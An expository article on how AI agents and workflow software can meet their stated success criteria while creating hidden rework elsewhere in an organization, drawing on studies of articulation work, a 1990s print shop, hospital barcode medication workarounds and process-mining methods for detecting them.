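# Detecting AI agents that meet their task specifications while adding hidden work for an organization

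## Tasks, success criteria and the work around them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions itself, such as editing files or sending messages. Organizations usually judge its work by a success criterion, a stated condition for counting the task as done, such as the tests passing, the form having no blanks, or the ticket closing. An agent can meet its criterion every time and still create extra work for other people. Sociologists and computer scientists studied this kind of extra work long before companies deployed AI agents, and most of the terms for it come from them.

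### One ticket

In an invented example, a company's monthly supplier report lists some suppliers twice. Someone in purchasing opens a ticket asking for a fix, with two success criteria. Each supplier should appear once, and the report program should still pass its automated tests. An AI agent finds the duplicates, changes the program to combine them, and opens a pull request, a proposed change to the software that someone must review before it is merged. The maintainer, who is responsible for the project and decides which changes to merge, sees that the tests pass and accepts the change. The ticket closes forty minutes after it was opened, and the agent did the job correctly by the ticket's criteria.

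Some of the duplicates were useful because a few suppliers have two bank accounts, one for each currency, and the payments clerk used the two rows to tell them apart. Without them, she spends a morning at the end of the month working out which invoices belong to which account. She records the time as "month-end close" because the work is part of the close. The buyer who deals with those suppliers spends an hour on the phone explaining a late payment. Three weeks later, the maintainer reverses part of the change under a new ticket, which also closes on time. By then the clerk has stopped trusting the report and keeps her own list of accounts in a spreadsheet.

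Hidden rework means correcting, redoing or undoing work that the records show as complete, when nobody records the effort against the task that caused it. The clerk's morning and the maintainer's reversal are both hidden rework. A downstream cost is time or harm that falls on someone other than the person or system credited with the task, or that falls later. The buyer's hour on the phone is a downstream cost even though it corrected nothing. The clerk's spreadsheet is a workaround, which is a departure from the prescribed procedure to get past an obstacle and finish the work. The ticket system keeps an event log, a time-stamped record of each step that people or programs take in it. That log would include the ticket's opening, the merge and the closure, but not the phone call or the spreadsheet.

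None of this yet shows that the agent added work for the company. A human programmer with the same ticket might have combined the same rows. Clerks sort out some accounts every month anyway, and suppliers always call about late payments. Only rework above the baseline, meaning the amount that would have occurred without the agent, counts against the agent.

### Articulation work

If the programmer had talked to the payments desk before changing the report, that conversation would have been articulation work, which means fitting people, tasks, tools and timing together so that the official work can proceed. "Articulation" here has its older sense of joining parts, as in an articulated lorry. In *The Articulation of Project Work*, the sociologist Strauss (1988) used the term for the specifics of putting together tasks, sequences of tasks and larger units such as subprojects. In an earlier essay,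 reprinted in *Creating Sociological Awareness*, he explains that somebody has to do this work because tasks are not automatically connected to one another or to the people who do them.

Strauss gives the example of nurses who, after certain kinds of routine surgery, get patients to cough and breathe deeply at regular intervals to prevent respiratory infection. Even this simple task depends on other work. The exercises hurt, so the nurses have to schedule them for when the pain is not at its peak, which depends on the medication a physician prescribed. They also need the patient's cooperation, so they must explain the exercises before the operation, because afterwards the patient is often too heavily medicated to understand them. If a nurse under pressure skips that conversation, the patient may resist the exercises, the ward may need breathing machinery and a respiratory therapist, and everyone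 else then has to fit their work around the therapist's. Someone who checked only whether the surgery went to plan would find nothing wrong, because the extra work appears days later in other people's schedules.

When such a project goes well, Strauss observed, nobody complains about a lack of coordination, and those involved may be unable to say how it happens. The coordination becomes visible for a while when something disrupts it. Strauss mentions the secretaries of research projects, whom colleagues regard as invaluable and whose coordinating appears in nobody's plan. A survey asking staff to list the coordinating they do will therefore miss some of it. An organization may discover what a person had been quietly doing only after an agent takes over the official part of that person's task.

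Strauss also drew on sociologist Susan Leigh Star's 1986 study of a large AI research program. Researchers carved out a problem, worked on it alone for a while and then "restored" it to the main project. He noted that this last step can become difficult when individuals have a lot of discretion and when the articulation work is tacit and spread across many people. An agent that takes a ticket and returns a finished change is in much the same position. Its success criterion usually covers carving out and solving the problem but not restoring it to the main project.

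Kjeld Schmidt and Liam Bannon made articulation work central to computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how computers can help people work together. AcaWiki's *Taking CSCW seriously*, a summary of their 1992 paper, reports its main proposal that the field should start from what cooperative work requires rather than from software for groups. People who depend on one another's work have to divide it, allocate it, schedule it and fit the pieces together, and they do this articulation work in addition to making the product. A newsletter post on the paper, also titled *taking cscw seriously*, concludes that software can support articulation work but cannot replace it.

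That seems right for the project-management software the post refers to, but it is less clear for AI agents. An agent that can send messages could have asked the payments clerk about the duplicate rows, and would then have done some of the articulation work itself. One has to measure whether agents do this often enough, and whether their questions take up more of colleagues' time than they save.

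### Why a written procedure runs out

A better ticket would have helped with the supplier report, but there are reasons to think that no ticket, however long, can list all the work its success depends on.

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that people use a plan as a resource while they act, and that the plan does not settle what they do in circumstances it left open. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) cites the book among studies of situations in which people did not follow plans and methods faithfully, even though the plans guided and constrained them.

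Software designers ran into the same difficulty when they turned plans into programs. In *Workplace Studies*, Luff, Hindmarsh and Heath (2000) discuss workflow systems, which lay out a sequence of tasks and pass each one to the right person at the right time. Designers could not define every contingency in advance, even when they let users build in optional paths. Users went around the systems and coordinated by other means, or put extra effort into making the pre-specified tasks fit the situation at hand. Luff and his co-editors doubt that more flexible sequences would fix this. The trouble may lie in how such systems specify tasks, since a task description can gloss over the parts that people accomplish together.

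Specifying how tasks fit together also leads to a regress, because each new instruction is itself a task that must be fitted to the others. Suppose the company adds the line "Check with payments before combining supplier records" to its procedure. Somebody must now decide which changes count as combining records, whom to ask when the clerk is on leave, and how long to wait for an answer while purchasing wants its report. Further lines would settle some of these questions and raise new ones.

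This argument is weaker for routine work. Strauss placed projects on two scales, from routine to nonroutine and from simple to complex, and a procedure can cover much of the work in a routine project. A hip replacement is complex, but surgical teams have done so many that they have standard responses to most of what goes wrong, including a backup electricity supply. Organizations learn from their tickets in the same way, and the company in the example can write a test for suppliers with two accounts. The success criterion for resetting a password may capture nearly everything that matters. The gap between a task's success criterion and its consequences will probably widen as tasks become less familiar and affect more people.

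### What makes work invisible

Invisible work is work that the organization's records and measures do not show. Articulation work is often invisible, but not always. A project manager, for example, has a job title and a salary for coordinating. Strauss called this kind of articulation work explicit and the kind that secretaries do implicit.

*Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999) starts from the claim that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People see work through indicators, such as straining muscles, a finished object or a changed state of affairs, and the indicators change with context. Whether work is invisible therefore depends on both the work and the indicator someone is using. The clerk's morning is visible to the colleague at the next desk but not to a manager whose indicator is closed tickets. The manager would see it if the company logged hours by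 cause.

The podcast Talking About Organizations, in its summary of the article, describes three combinations of visible and invisible workers and products. In the first, people see the product but not the worker, as when the owner of a clean house never notices the cleaner. The buyer is an example of the second, a visible worker with no visible product, because anyone could see the buyer on the phone that afternoon but there was nothing to show for it. In the third, both are invisible. According to the podcast, Star worried that managers pursuing efficiency concentrate on activities they can observe and measure, and overlook the background work that the rest depends on. Designers then build systems that leave this work out, and the systems disappoint their users.

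### Workarounds, harmful and useful

Alter, a professor of information systems, based his theory on more than 300 articles. He defines a workaround broadly, as a goal-driven change to part of an existing way of working, made to overcome or bypass something that people perceive as keeping them from their goals. A workaround requires an established process or practice, a goal, an obstacle, and someone able to imagine and carry out a way past the obstacle. Mistakes and accidents do not qualify, because nobody makes them to get past an obstacle. By this definition, the clerk's spreadsheet was a workaround, but the agent's merging of the supplier rows was not.

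Some workarounds create problems for other people. Alter cites insurance call centers where the software required operators to fill in data fields before it would give a price, because the designers wanted complete records. Operators typed in dummy data to get the quote, and the software accepted it. The records were complete but partly false, and whoever used the customer data afterwards had to work with false entries.

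Other workarounds are repairs. Alter also describes engineering analysts who knew from experience that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids. They got right answers by entering temperature coefficients as though the pipes would run cold. Banning that workaround to enforce compliance would have made the engineering worse. *A Situational Perspective on Workarounds in IT-enabled business processes*, a 2014 conference paper, finds the same split in research on business processes, where people concerned with compliance study workarounds as failures of control and those concerned with redesign study them as a source of improvement. According to *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms*, a workaround can, with suitable governance, become the official practice or prompt a redesign that removes the misfit behind it.

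In *Making AI Functional with Workarounds*, Lee, Narayan and colleagues (2025) give an insider's account of a university project meant to let non-technical staff use a large language model. The project stalled because of the product's technical limits and disputes over territory, and a workaround got it moving again. They treat the workaround as invisible labor that made the system function, and add that such fixes can create unofficial "shadow" systems and hide the effort behind them. A participant's account of one project cannot show how common such workarounds are.

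A count of workarounds is a poor measure of how much work they add, because it may include repairs that save time. Studies also count different things. *Conceptualizing Workarounds* (Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk, 2019) found that researchers had applied the word to different phenomena. Alter asked in 2014 when software might be able to design and perform workarounds autonomously, and an agent that edits files and runs programs can now do so. Its workaround may meet the task's success criterion but leave a colleague to find out what the agent bypassed.

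### The accounting

The benefit of an agent, in hours, is

**B = S − V − (R − R₀)**

S is the time saved on the task itself. V is the time people spend supervising: writing instructions, watching progress and reviewing the result. R is the time people spend on rework after the task counts as complete, and R₀ is the baseline. Both rework terms have to include time spent explaining and working around problems as well as correcting them, or the sum will omit the buyer's phone call. V ends and R begins at completion, so the time the maintainer spends carefully reading a change belongs to V if she does it before merging and to R if she does it afterwards because something broke. Harm that can't sensibly be converted into hours, such as a supplier's loss of patience, needs a separate record.

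If the company's dashboard records only S, it can't show whether the agent causes a loss, which happens whenever V + (R − R₀) is greater than S. Two departments could report identical savings while one gained and the other lost. A rising S doesn't show that the company is gaining either, because more completed tickets also mean more to review and more chances of rework. If the agent leaves less rework than people did, R − R₀ is negative, and omitting it makes the agent look less useful than it is.

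Costs get past such a dashboard by three routes, and a single cost can take more than one of them.

Purchasing asked for the fix and got it, but the extra work fell to the payments clerk, and nobody asked her whether the ticket had gone well. If the people who decide how much to use an agent answer only for their own department's hours, they can count those hours correctly and still misjudge the effect on the company's total. Economists have a formal account of how effort shifts toward whatever an organization measures, which applies here.

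**The extra work appears later.** The clerk's trouble began at the end of the month, and the maintainer's reversal came three weeks after the merge. An evaluation that stops when the ticket closes will miss both, however thoroughly it covers the ticket itself.

**The extra work is recorded under another heading.** The clerk recorded her morning honestly, and the company's total of hours worked is accurate, but the records don't link "month-end close" back to the supplier report. The record of the maintainer's reversal is worse, because it appears as a new ticket, successfully closed. If the company had given that ticket to the agent, the dashboard would have added the time saved on the repair to the time saved on the original change.

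## A workflow system in a print shop, 1995

In the mid-1990s a British printing company installed software to record each job as it moved across the shop floor. The software printed nothing and made no decisions about the work, so it was not an AI agent, but it met its success criterion, which was to give the customer a full account of the work and the charges for it. Producing that account took extra work, which the account did not include.

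Bowers, Button and Sharrock (1995) studied the company and gave it the pseudonym Establishment Printers in *Workflow From Within and Without*. It employed more than 2,000 people around the UK, and its equipment ranged from hot-metal presses to digital copiers. It had recently won contracts to take over the print rooms of government organizations. The researchers concentrated on three sites that served a single government department, one in London and two in the north of England.

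The department's invitation to tender had asked for a management information system with "real time shopfloor data-capture", and a legally binding contract then required the company to use one. At monthly audit meetings, the two sides used the system's reports to check that the company was delivering the agreed service. The company therefore couldn't drop the system, however badly it suited the work.

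*Disempowerment and Resistance in the Print Industry*, a later article by Button, Mason and Sharrock on the same company, lists the field methods as observation, unstructured interviews, video and audio recordings, and notes. The contract was nearly a year old when the 1995 paper was written, so the staff had had time to get used to the software. Rank Xerox employed Button and supported the other two researchers. Naver Labs Europe's *LARGE SCALE DOCUMENT PRODUCTION*, a page on the same three researchers' work with a large printing organization, lists better print technology among the uses of their findings. Their sponsor therefore had a commercial reason to want an accurate picture of print work.

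### What the system recorded

The researchers called the software PRINTFLOW PF2. Administrative staff in the front office used it to register each job's customer, cost code, deadline and sequence of processes, such as copying and then binding. On the shop floor, operators used keypads at "shopstations" to enter their identity and the job number when they started a process. When they finished, they entered both again, along with the materials they had used and wasted.

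The company hoped to use these entries for invoices, stock control and a live view of work at all three sites. The reports mattered most, because the company could use them to show the department that it was keeping to the contract.

PF2's designers had modeled a print job as a series of processes, each with one operator and each finished before the next began. No operator could be logged on to two processes at once. PF2 didn't control the presses, so people could still physically work in other ways. The print shop's staff nevertheless ran into serious trouble with it, although one might expect such a system to interfere less than office software that controls the documents people work on.

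### How the shop floor ordered its jobs

Jobs often arrived with little notice, and the shop ran a same-day counter service alongside work with a ten-day deadline. Staff tried to keep what they called a smooth flow, in which no operator was overloaded while others were idle and no job held up the rest. PF2 interfered with each of the several methods they used to do this.

Each job traveled in a clear jacket with a copy of the order, called a docket. Staff sorted the in-trays by delivery date, but operators rarely worked through them in order. On a digital machine, an operator would start a run of several thousand plain copies, which needed only an occasional check and more paper, and meanwhile scan and clean up the next few originals. PF2, the workflow system, would not accept the scanning because she was already logged on to the copying. She could wait until the run finished to scan, which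 wasted her time, or scan without logging it. But scanning was laborious, and the company wanted to bill for it separately. If she didn't log it, the company would be charging for work it had no record of.

Staff also "jumped the gun" by starting jobs before the paperwork existed. If a monthly report always had the same cover, they could print the cover early. Customers phoned in repeat orders for stored documents and sent the order form later. Button and colleagues describe operators checking the front office, with the administrators' full cooperation, for phone memos awaiting the next morning's data entry. PF2 required a job number for every entry, so staff couldn't log a job that had started early. If they kept notes and entered the job later, the live view and the stock figures were wrong in the meantime.

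Operators helped one another without being asked. They could see and hear each other's machines, and a skilled printer could tell from a change in pitch that a paper tray was nearly empty. On a big digital job, one person might refill the paper while another unloaded copies and a third scanned the next pages. PF2 accepted only one name per process, so the three had to agree on who would be recorded as doing the work, and the other two might appear idle. If a colleague took over a run at lunchtime, he had to log it under the first operator's identity, so the record didn't show her lunch break. Operators were also now formally answerable for any waste or paper jams logged under their numbers, and Button and colleagues report that this made them warier of helping each other.

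When one person was overloaded, someone with time to spare took the work. At one northern site, a large window separated the shop floor from the counter, where a worker the researchers call Mary served customers. The front office gave her simple, non-urgent jobs that she could put down when a customer came in. An operator who needed help could look up at Mary, get a nod and hand over a job. PF2 had no way to show this arrangement. It also suited Mary's counter work badly, because it required a job's details before she could finish the copying. Treating all counter work as one continuous job would have avoided the delay, but then the company could not have billed each customer separately.

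Logging itself also took time. A job with unusual materials and some waste could take several minutes to enter, and an operator might handle tens of jobs a day. Recording two copies took about as long as recording 20,000, so the burden was heaviest on small jobs, and customers at the counter waited while staff pressed keys. This time counts toward V, the cost of supervision defined in the previous section, because logging was mainly meant to let the customer check the work.

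### Overtime in London, paper in the north

The London site kept trying to log work as it happened, using two features in PF2. One, "Gang job", let an operator record several jobs together by entering one total for each material, which the software divided equally among the jobs. If a two-copy job and a 200-copy job went through together, each would appear to have used 101 sheets. A job printed entirely on white paper could be recorded as using 0.09 sheets of blue. Staff could therefore use the feature only when very similar jobs happened to arrive at the same time.

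The other feature, "labour charge", let an operator record a second process while logged on to the first, but only after she had finished the second one. She had to keep her own note of when she had started it. London staff had worked overtime every week since the contract began. In six months they had cleared their in-trays within the working day only once, after PF2 had been out of service for three days.

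The two northern sites tried PF2's own features and then gave up on live recording. Administrative staff still registered the jobs each morning, but nobody used the shopstations after that. Operators organized the work as they always had and wrote what they did on the dockets. At the end of the day or the start of the next, one administrative worker collected the dockets and typed the details into PF2. This restored the shop floor's flexibility, but it took up that worker's time, and the company lost the live view of its work that it had hoped for.

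Button and colleagues argue against reading this as workers resisting surveillance. Local managers helped to devise the arrangement, the paper records held the same kind of information that PF2 required, and the operators were enthusiastic about their other digital machines. They objected to the way PF2 collected information, not to keeping records. Their workaround was closer to a repair, like that of the engineers in Alter's example who entered false temperatures to get correct results.

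### Complete records, wrong times

The northern records looked good. Each job listed its customer, operators, materials and processes in an order the software would accept. The department received what appeared to be an automatic record from the machines and, according to Button and colleagues, seemed fully satisfied. It would not have accepted the operators' paper records as objective, although the administrator had typed in exactly those records.

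The entries were reconstructions that could give a fair account of what a job had used and why it cost what it did, but they could not show how the work unfolded, including early starts, interruptions and shared tasks. A manager who checked PF2 mid-morning would have seen the day's jobs registered but no sign of anyone working on them.

Someone analyzing only PF2's data could have badly misjudged the three sites. The northern staff had stopped using the system on the shop floor, but their records would have looked orderly, while London's had labour charges and odd paper quantities scattered through them. The analyst would naturally have inferred that the northern staff had taken to the system. The analyst would also have missed the time staff spent filling in PF2, because the system stored time against print jobs and this work was not a print job. London's overtime would presumably have appeared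 in the payroll, but nothing would have connected it to the software.

Late entry can leave traces, though. In *Enhancing Event Log Quality*, Fischer, Goel and colleagues developed automatic checks for doubtful times in event logs. One check looks for several events with identical times, which can happen when a form gives everything entered on it the time of submission. Some systems record separately when an action happened and when it was entered. Medication records often do this, and *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* notes that the gap can be large when nurses are busy. With entry times from the northern sites, an analyst would have seen that a whole day's work was entered in one batch.

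Another of the checks would have given the wrong answer at Establishment Printers. Fischer and colleagues explicitly assume that people don't multitask, so the check flags anyone who starts one task before finishing the last. Skilled operators at the shop routinely overlapped tasks. An accurate log of their work would have failed the check, while PF2's log would have passed because the software did not allow overlaps.

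After-the-fact entry is a useful sign of hidden work because it is easy to look for. *Data Quality Problems in Process Mining and What To Do About Them* (2016), by Fluxicon, which sells software for analyzing event logs, describes a Dutch insurer whose staff worked on claims at their desks, put them in a pile and logged everything at the end of the week. Fluxicon concluded that the system wasn't helping the claims handlers, because they would otherwise have wanted to use it as they worked, and that analyzing the recorded times was "close to useless".

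Late entry can have other causes. Fluxicon gives the example of a doctor who sees patients all day and writes up her notes in the evening, in which case an analyst can still count work by the day. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, interviewed 12 nurses at a Chinese hospital. The nurses forgot entries and caught up before going home, or ticked off a whole morning's patient education at noon. Sometimes they gave a drug before the doctor had updated the order and recorded it afterwards, and yet, as one of them put it, "the time on your records looks perfect". A batch of late entries is a reason to watch the work, but it doesn't establish how much work the system adds.

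### What the customer needed

The department needed to know what it was paying for, and the company needed to be able to justify its charges, so Bowers and colleagues do not conclude that the company should have been free to scrap PF2. They borrow Suchman's term "technologies of accountability" for systems that document actions people must answer for, much as a bookkeeper's ledger does. They allow that a system like PF2 might be a reasonable solution if the company expects the extra work and includes it in its bid, and if customers avoid demands that backfire on them.

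Dourish (2001), in *Process Descriptions as Organisational Accounting Devices*, suggests that workflow systems may succeed for reasons that have little to do with how people do their everyday work. Martin, O'Neill and colleagues, in *'Colour, it's just a constant problem'*, cite the print shop and caution that people who complain that a system fits existing practice badly can overlook that organizations buy new systems to change what people do.

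The contract may have mattered as much as the software. In *Workflow Systems*, Grinter (2000) compared the print shop with two software companies whose developers used a system with similar features to manage code changes. The system helped the developers, partly because they could see who else was working on related code before changing anything. When developers at one company found the system's problem-reporting feature too restrictive, their managers let them change how they used it. At Establishment Printers, the records were used only for auditing, and managers were not free to allow such changes.

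### What observation could establish

The researchers saw things that PF2 could not have recorded, such as the nod through the window and the unused keypads. Interviews alone might have missed some of these because, as Strauss noted, people can't always say how they coordinate. Interviews are still cheaper, and researchers have since used them with office teams that work alongside an AI agent. By watching, Bowers and his colleagues could also trace how a rule in the software affected an operator's choices. They give a convincing account of how PF2 disrupted the work and who had to deal with the consequences.

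The paper gives no total for the overtime and no figure for the time the northern administrators spent typing, so we can't tell how much work was added. Suppose an operator logged 20 jobs a day. Logging would take ten minutes at 30 seconds per job, or forty minutes at two minutes per job. The fieldwork is compatible with either figure, so it can't settle whether London's approach took more time than the northern one.

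There is no baseline either. The overtime in London began with the contract, which had other demands besides PF2, so some of it might have occurred without the software. The cleared in-trays after the three-day breakdown suggest that PF2 was slowing people down, but that happened only once and may have coincided with a quiet week.

Observers can produce numbers if they time what they see. In *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering*, Bradley, Barbosa and colleagues (2026) compared the recorded times of 1,217 operating-room events at a children's hospital with the times their observers noted. They found that 17% of the records were off by more than a minute. The figure was 1.3% when nurses entered the time immediately and 38% when they entered it more than 20 minutes late. Bradley and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which staff reported problems with surgical instruments at only 2.6%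 of the rate that observers found.

Achieving that precision for six kinds of event, out of the roughly 253 items that nurses could document in a typical operation, took ten weeks of observation. The nurses knew that observers were present, which may have made them more careful. The result is an error rate for the records, so a hospital that wanted to know how many hours its staff spent keeping them would have to time that separately.

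## Barcode scanning of medicines in hospitals

Many hospitals have software that records each dose of medicine a nurse gives and checks whether it is correct, whereas the print shop's software recorded jobs without checking them. Before giving a dose, the nurse scans its barcode and another on the patient's wristband. The success criterion is that the medicine matches an order for that patient.

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes the intended steps. The nurse scans her badge to open the system, collects the medicines from a supply area and compares their labels with the patient's electronic record. She then scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, gives the medicine and documents it. These steps should confirm the five "rights" of giving medicines: the right patient, drug, dose, route and time.

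If the scans don't match the order, the system sounds an alarm or displays a warning. The nurse can correct the mistake, or override the alert and enter a reason. She can also override when a barcode is missing or won't scan. A central database logs every alert, override and dose.

The software can establish that a medicine's barcode agrees with a patient's barcode. It can't establish that the patient's barcode is on the patient.

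### Fifteen workarounds and their causes

Koppel and his colleagues studied these systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. One was a 470-bed academic hospital in the Midwest, and the other four belonged to an East Coast group with 929 beds. The researchers worked separately until they compared notes and realized they were all seeing workarounds.

They carried out 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, and interviewed 29 nurses as well as pharmacists and managers. They also sat in on staff meetings about the system. At the Midwestern hospital, a staff team mapped the whole process and listed 202 ways it could fail, 92 of which involved the barcode system. The researchers also analyzed a month of override logs from the East Coast hospitals.

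The researchers identified 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient. In one, nurses documented a medicine as given before the patient had swallowed it. In the other seven, staff did a step in an unauthorized way. A nurse with four packages of tablets might scan one of them four times, although another could contain a different strength. Some nurses muted the alarms to avoid disturbing patients. Others carried the scanner into a room and left the computer in the corridor, where they couldn't see its warnings.

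The researchers also listed 31 probable causes, many of them mundane. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries failed, and some computer carts didn't fit into patients' rooms. On some medicines, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode. Most causes contributed to several workarounds, so fixing one cause would rarely have eliminated any workaround.

Following the rules could also add work. If the pharmacy sent a 10 mg tablet for a 20 mg order, the nurse had to document a partial dose, explain it, and create an order for the rest. Koppel and his co-authors did not time any of this, so their study can't show whether nurses lost or gained time overall. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative studies, found reports of both slower work and time saved compared with paper.

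### What the override rates measure

The logs for December 2005 covered 307,698 medicine administrations. Nurses overrode the medicine check in 31,772 of them, or 10.3%. They overrode the patient check 6,035 times out of 142,203, or 4.2%. Both figures exclude overrides whose reasons were too ambiguous to classify.

Koppel and colleagues caution that the overrides don't show how common any workaround or cause was. A nurse who enters "barcode torn" is using the system's own provision for exceptions rather than working around it. Many of the reasons were vague. In 24,620 of the medicine overrides, staff reported that the barcode wouldn't scan without specifying whether the label, the scanner or something else was at fault. The reasons for patient overrides were more specific, and 3,631 of them cited a missing or unreadable wristband.

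The researchers listed their sources of evidence for each of the 15 types of workaround. Observation contributed to 13, but the override log contributed to only three: giving a medicine without scanning the patient, giving it without scanning the medicine, and documenting a full dose after giving part of one.

The system did catch mistakes. In the year from June 2006, staff at the four East Coast hospitals apparently responded to 23,828 mismatch alerts by changing the medicine or the patient instead of overriding. That was nearly four for every thousand times they gave a medicine or identified a patient. Any judgment of the system has to weigh these against the errors that workarounds let through. The study lists the errors that each workaround could lead to, but it did not count how many occurred or measure harm to patients.

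### A barcode away from the bedside

Nurses at these hospitals made extra copies of patients' barcodes and attached them to carts, doorjambs, clipboards, supply rooms and the scanners themselves. Some wore copies for several patients on a belt ring or around a sleeve. They did this because scanning the wristband itself could be impractical. It might be under a sterile dressing or on a patient who had finally fallen asleep, or the computer might be plugged into a socket in the corridor.

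Suppose a nurse at her cart has a blood pressure tablet for the patient in room 4. She scans the tablet and then a copy of the patient's barcode taped to the cart. Both match the order, so no alarm sounds. A colleague interrupts her with a question, and afterwards she walks into room 5 by mistake and gives the tablet to the patient there.

Scanning the wristband in room 5 would have set off an alert, but the nurse did her scan at the cart, before she went to the wrong bed. The log shows the correct nurse, patient, drug, dose and time, with no alert and no override. If a doctor later finds that the patient in room 4 still has high blood pressure, the doctor may conclude from the record that the tablet isn't working and raise the dose.

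The log entry would be the same if the nurse walked into the right room, as she would on most days, or if she had scanned the real wristband at the bedside. The hospital therefore can't use these entries to count the copied scans or the mistakes that follow from them.

A more careful colleague could look worse in the records. If she found a soaked wristband, overrode the check and asked the patient's name, the dose she gave would count toward the 4.2%. A hospital that ranked wards by override rate would place a ward that used copies above one where nurses did as she did.

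Koppel and his co-authors learned about the copies from observation, interviews, staff meetings and the mapping exercise. The nurses, like those in the operating-room study, knew that researchers were watching and may have used fewer workarounds than usual. A later study in four Dutch hospitals tried to avoid this problem with disguised observation, in which the people observed don't know the observer's real purpose. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* used data from that study.

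### Searching event logs for signs

Observation takes a lot of time, and hospitals already have the logs. Process mining uses event logs to reconstruct how people carried out a process. Analysts often compare the log with an official model of the process and list the differences. Some differences will be workarounds, but others will be mistakes or sensible exceptions. The official model may also be incomplete, which *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context* (2023) identifies as an obstacle in its study of one small or medium-sized company.

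*The SWORD is Mightier than the Interview*, by Van der Waal, Beerepoot and colleagues, presents 22 patterns that may indicate a workaround. They took 16 from earlier research on process mining and derived six from 81 workarounds already known from five healthcare organizations. In their method, SWORD (semi-automated workaround detection), a program finds the cases that fit a pattern, and someone who knows the work decides whether they are workarounds. Analysts can use 13 of the patterns to discover new workarounds, but can use the other nine only to monitor workarounds already described.

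The patterns cover the order of steps, their timing, the people who carry them out and the data they enter. In *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds*, Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues give examples of each from a Dutch hospital. They had found 51 workarounds by observing and interviewing staff at five other healthcare organizations, and they detected eight of these in the hospital's logs. A team at the hospital had picked those eight partly because they were feasible to study with data, so eight in 51 is not a detection rate.

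The hospital's handbook told nurses to screen patients for malnutrition after admission, but one patient arrived at 15:39, was screened at 15:48 and was not admitted until 18:24. Nurses explained that early screening was more efficient, and Beerepoot and her co-authors suggest that the hospital could make it standard practice. A check that counted only screenings done after admission would have recorded this patient as not screened.

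**Late entries and batches.** Nurses had to measure vital signs and enter them before 9:00. One set was recorded as measured at 8:00 but entered at 11:04. The nurses blamed time pressure before the doctors' visits and a shortage of portable computers at that hour. Van der Waal and his co-authors searched the records of the University Medical Center Utrecht for batches and found that one staff member had entered five vital signs for each of five patients between 8:58:07 and 9:00:53. Nobody could have measured five patients in under three minutes, so this person must have taken the measurements earlier and kept them somewhere else.

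At the hospital that Beerepoot and her co-authors studied, regular nurses could place a one-time medication order in an emergency, but some also did so in place of a physician when none was available or willing to enter the prescription. An order for morphine at 16:42 looked normal by itself. It stood out only because one-time orders made up a far larger share of medication orders on that ward than on other wards.

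In *Business Process Workarounds*, Outmazgin and Soffer checked for the same thing in a purchasing process by comparing the people who approved each request with a list of those authorized to do so. Only one employee was authorized to give financial approval, but other people gave 304 of the 3,326 approvals. One of them gave 44 approvals scattered over two years, whereas approvals from someone with temporary permission to cover for an absent colleague should fall within a few short periods.

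**Unexpected data.** A malnutrition score of 3 or more required a consultation with a dietitian, but nurses also arranged consultations for patients with lower scores. They explained that a patient with swallowing problems who needed tube feeding could benefit from a dietitian despite a low score. The rule was at fault because it left out clinical facts that the nurses knew.

### Six entries worked by hand

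The following log is invented. Under the ward's rules, a nurse must scan each patient at the bedside, and a second nurse must check every insulin dose before the patient receives it.

| Entry | Time | Login | Patient | Action logged | Alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 08:02:10 | Nurse A | 1 | Tablet and patient scanned, dose given | None |
| 2 | 08:09:40 | Nurse A | 2 | Tablet and patient scanned, dose given | None |
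| 3 | 08:09:56 | Nurse A | 3 | Tablet and patient scanned, dose given | None |
| 4 | 08:10:13 | Nurse A | 4 | Tablet and patient scanned, dose given | None |
| 5 | 08:21:30 | Nurse A | 5 | Insulin and patient scanned, dose given | None |
| 6 | 08:24:10 | Nurse B | 5 | Second check of insulin | None |

An analyst looks for batches by calculating the time between Nurse A's consecutive entries. The gaps are 7 minutes 30 seconds, 16 seconds, 17 seconds, and 11 minutes 17 seconds. Walking to another bed, scanning and giving a tablet should take at least a minute, so the analyst flags any shorter gap between entries for different patients. This identifies entries 2, 3 and 4 as a batch.

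Next, the analyst checks the order of steps. A second nurse should check the insulin before the dose, but the log records this check 2 minutes 40 seconds after the dose, so the analyst flags patient 5 too. A search for insulin doses with only one login finds nothing, because both nurses logged in.

The analyst then asks the ward what happened, because two different events could have produced the same log. Nurse A may have scanned three copied barcodes at her cart and then taken the tablets around. Or patients 2, 3 and 4 may have been having breakfast at the same table, where she scanned their wristbands one after another and watched each of them swallow a tablet.

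The insulin record also has at least two explanations. Nurse B may have checked the dose before Nurse A gave it and entered the check later. Van der Waal and his co-authors describe something similar at a urology clinic, where nurses checked each other's medicines aloud but didn't record the checks because doing so took too long. Alternatively, Nurse A may have forgotten the check and asked Nurse B to fill it in afterwards. The patient had the protection the rule was meant to provide only in the first case.

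Entry 1 passes every test, but it would also pass if Nurse A had scanned a barcode taped to the doorjamb. The ward could therefore find innocent explanations for both flags and still miss a dangerous workaround in Entry 1, because nobody asked about that entry.

The results also depend on the limit the analyst chose. A ten-second limit would find no batch, and an eight-minute limit would add entry 1, which was probably the start of an ordinary round. Any such limit is based on how fast people work. An AI agent can properly update five records in a few seconds, so a rule like this would flag much of its normal work. It could still help find batches among the entries of the agent's human colleagues.

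### How many flags staff confirmed

In *Forging the LongSWORD*, Löhr, Bartelheimer and colleagues (2024) applied the SWORD patterns at two German companies and asked staff who knew the work about the results. They also added two patterns. One company, which has 240 employees, makes pressure relief equipment, and its log covered 41,526 orders. The other supplies fuel and industrial gases, and its log covered 103,625 purchases. Seventeen of the 24 patterns suited the data at each company.

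| Company | Patterns leading to a confirmed workaround | Patterns giving only false alarms | Patterns finding nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment manufacturer | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Fuel supplier | 1 | 5 | 11 |

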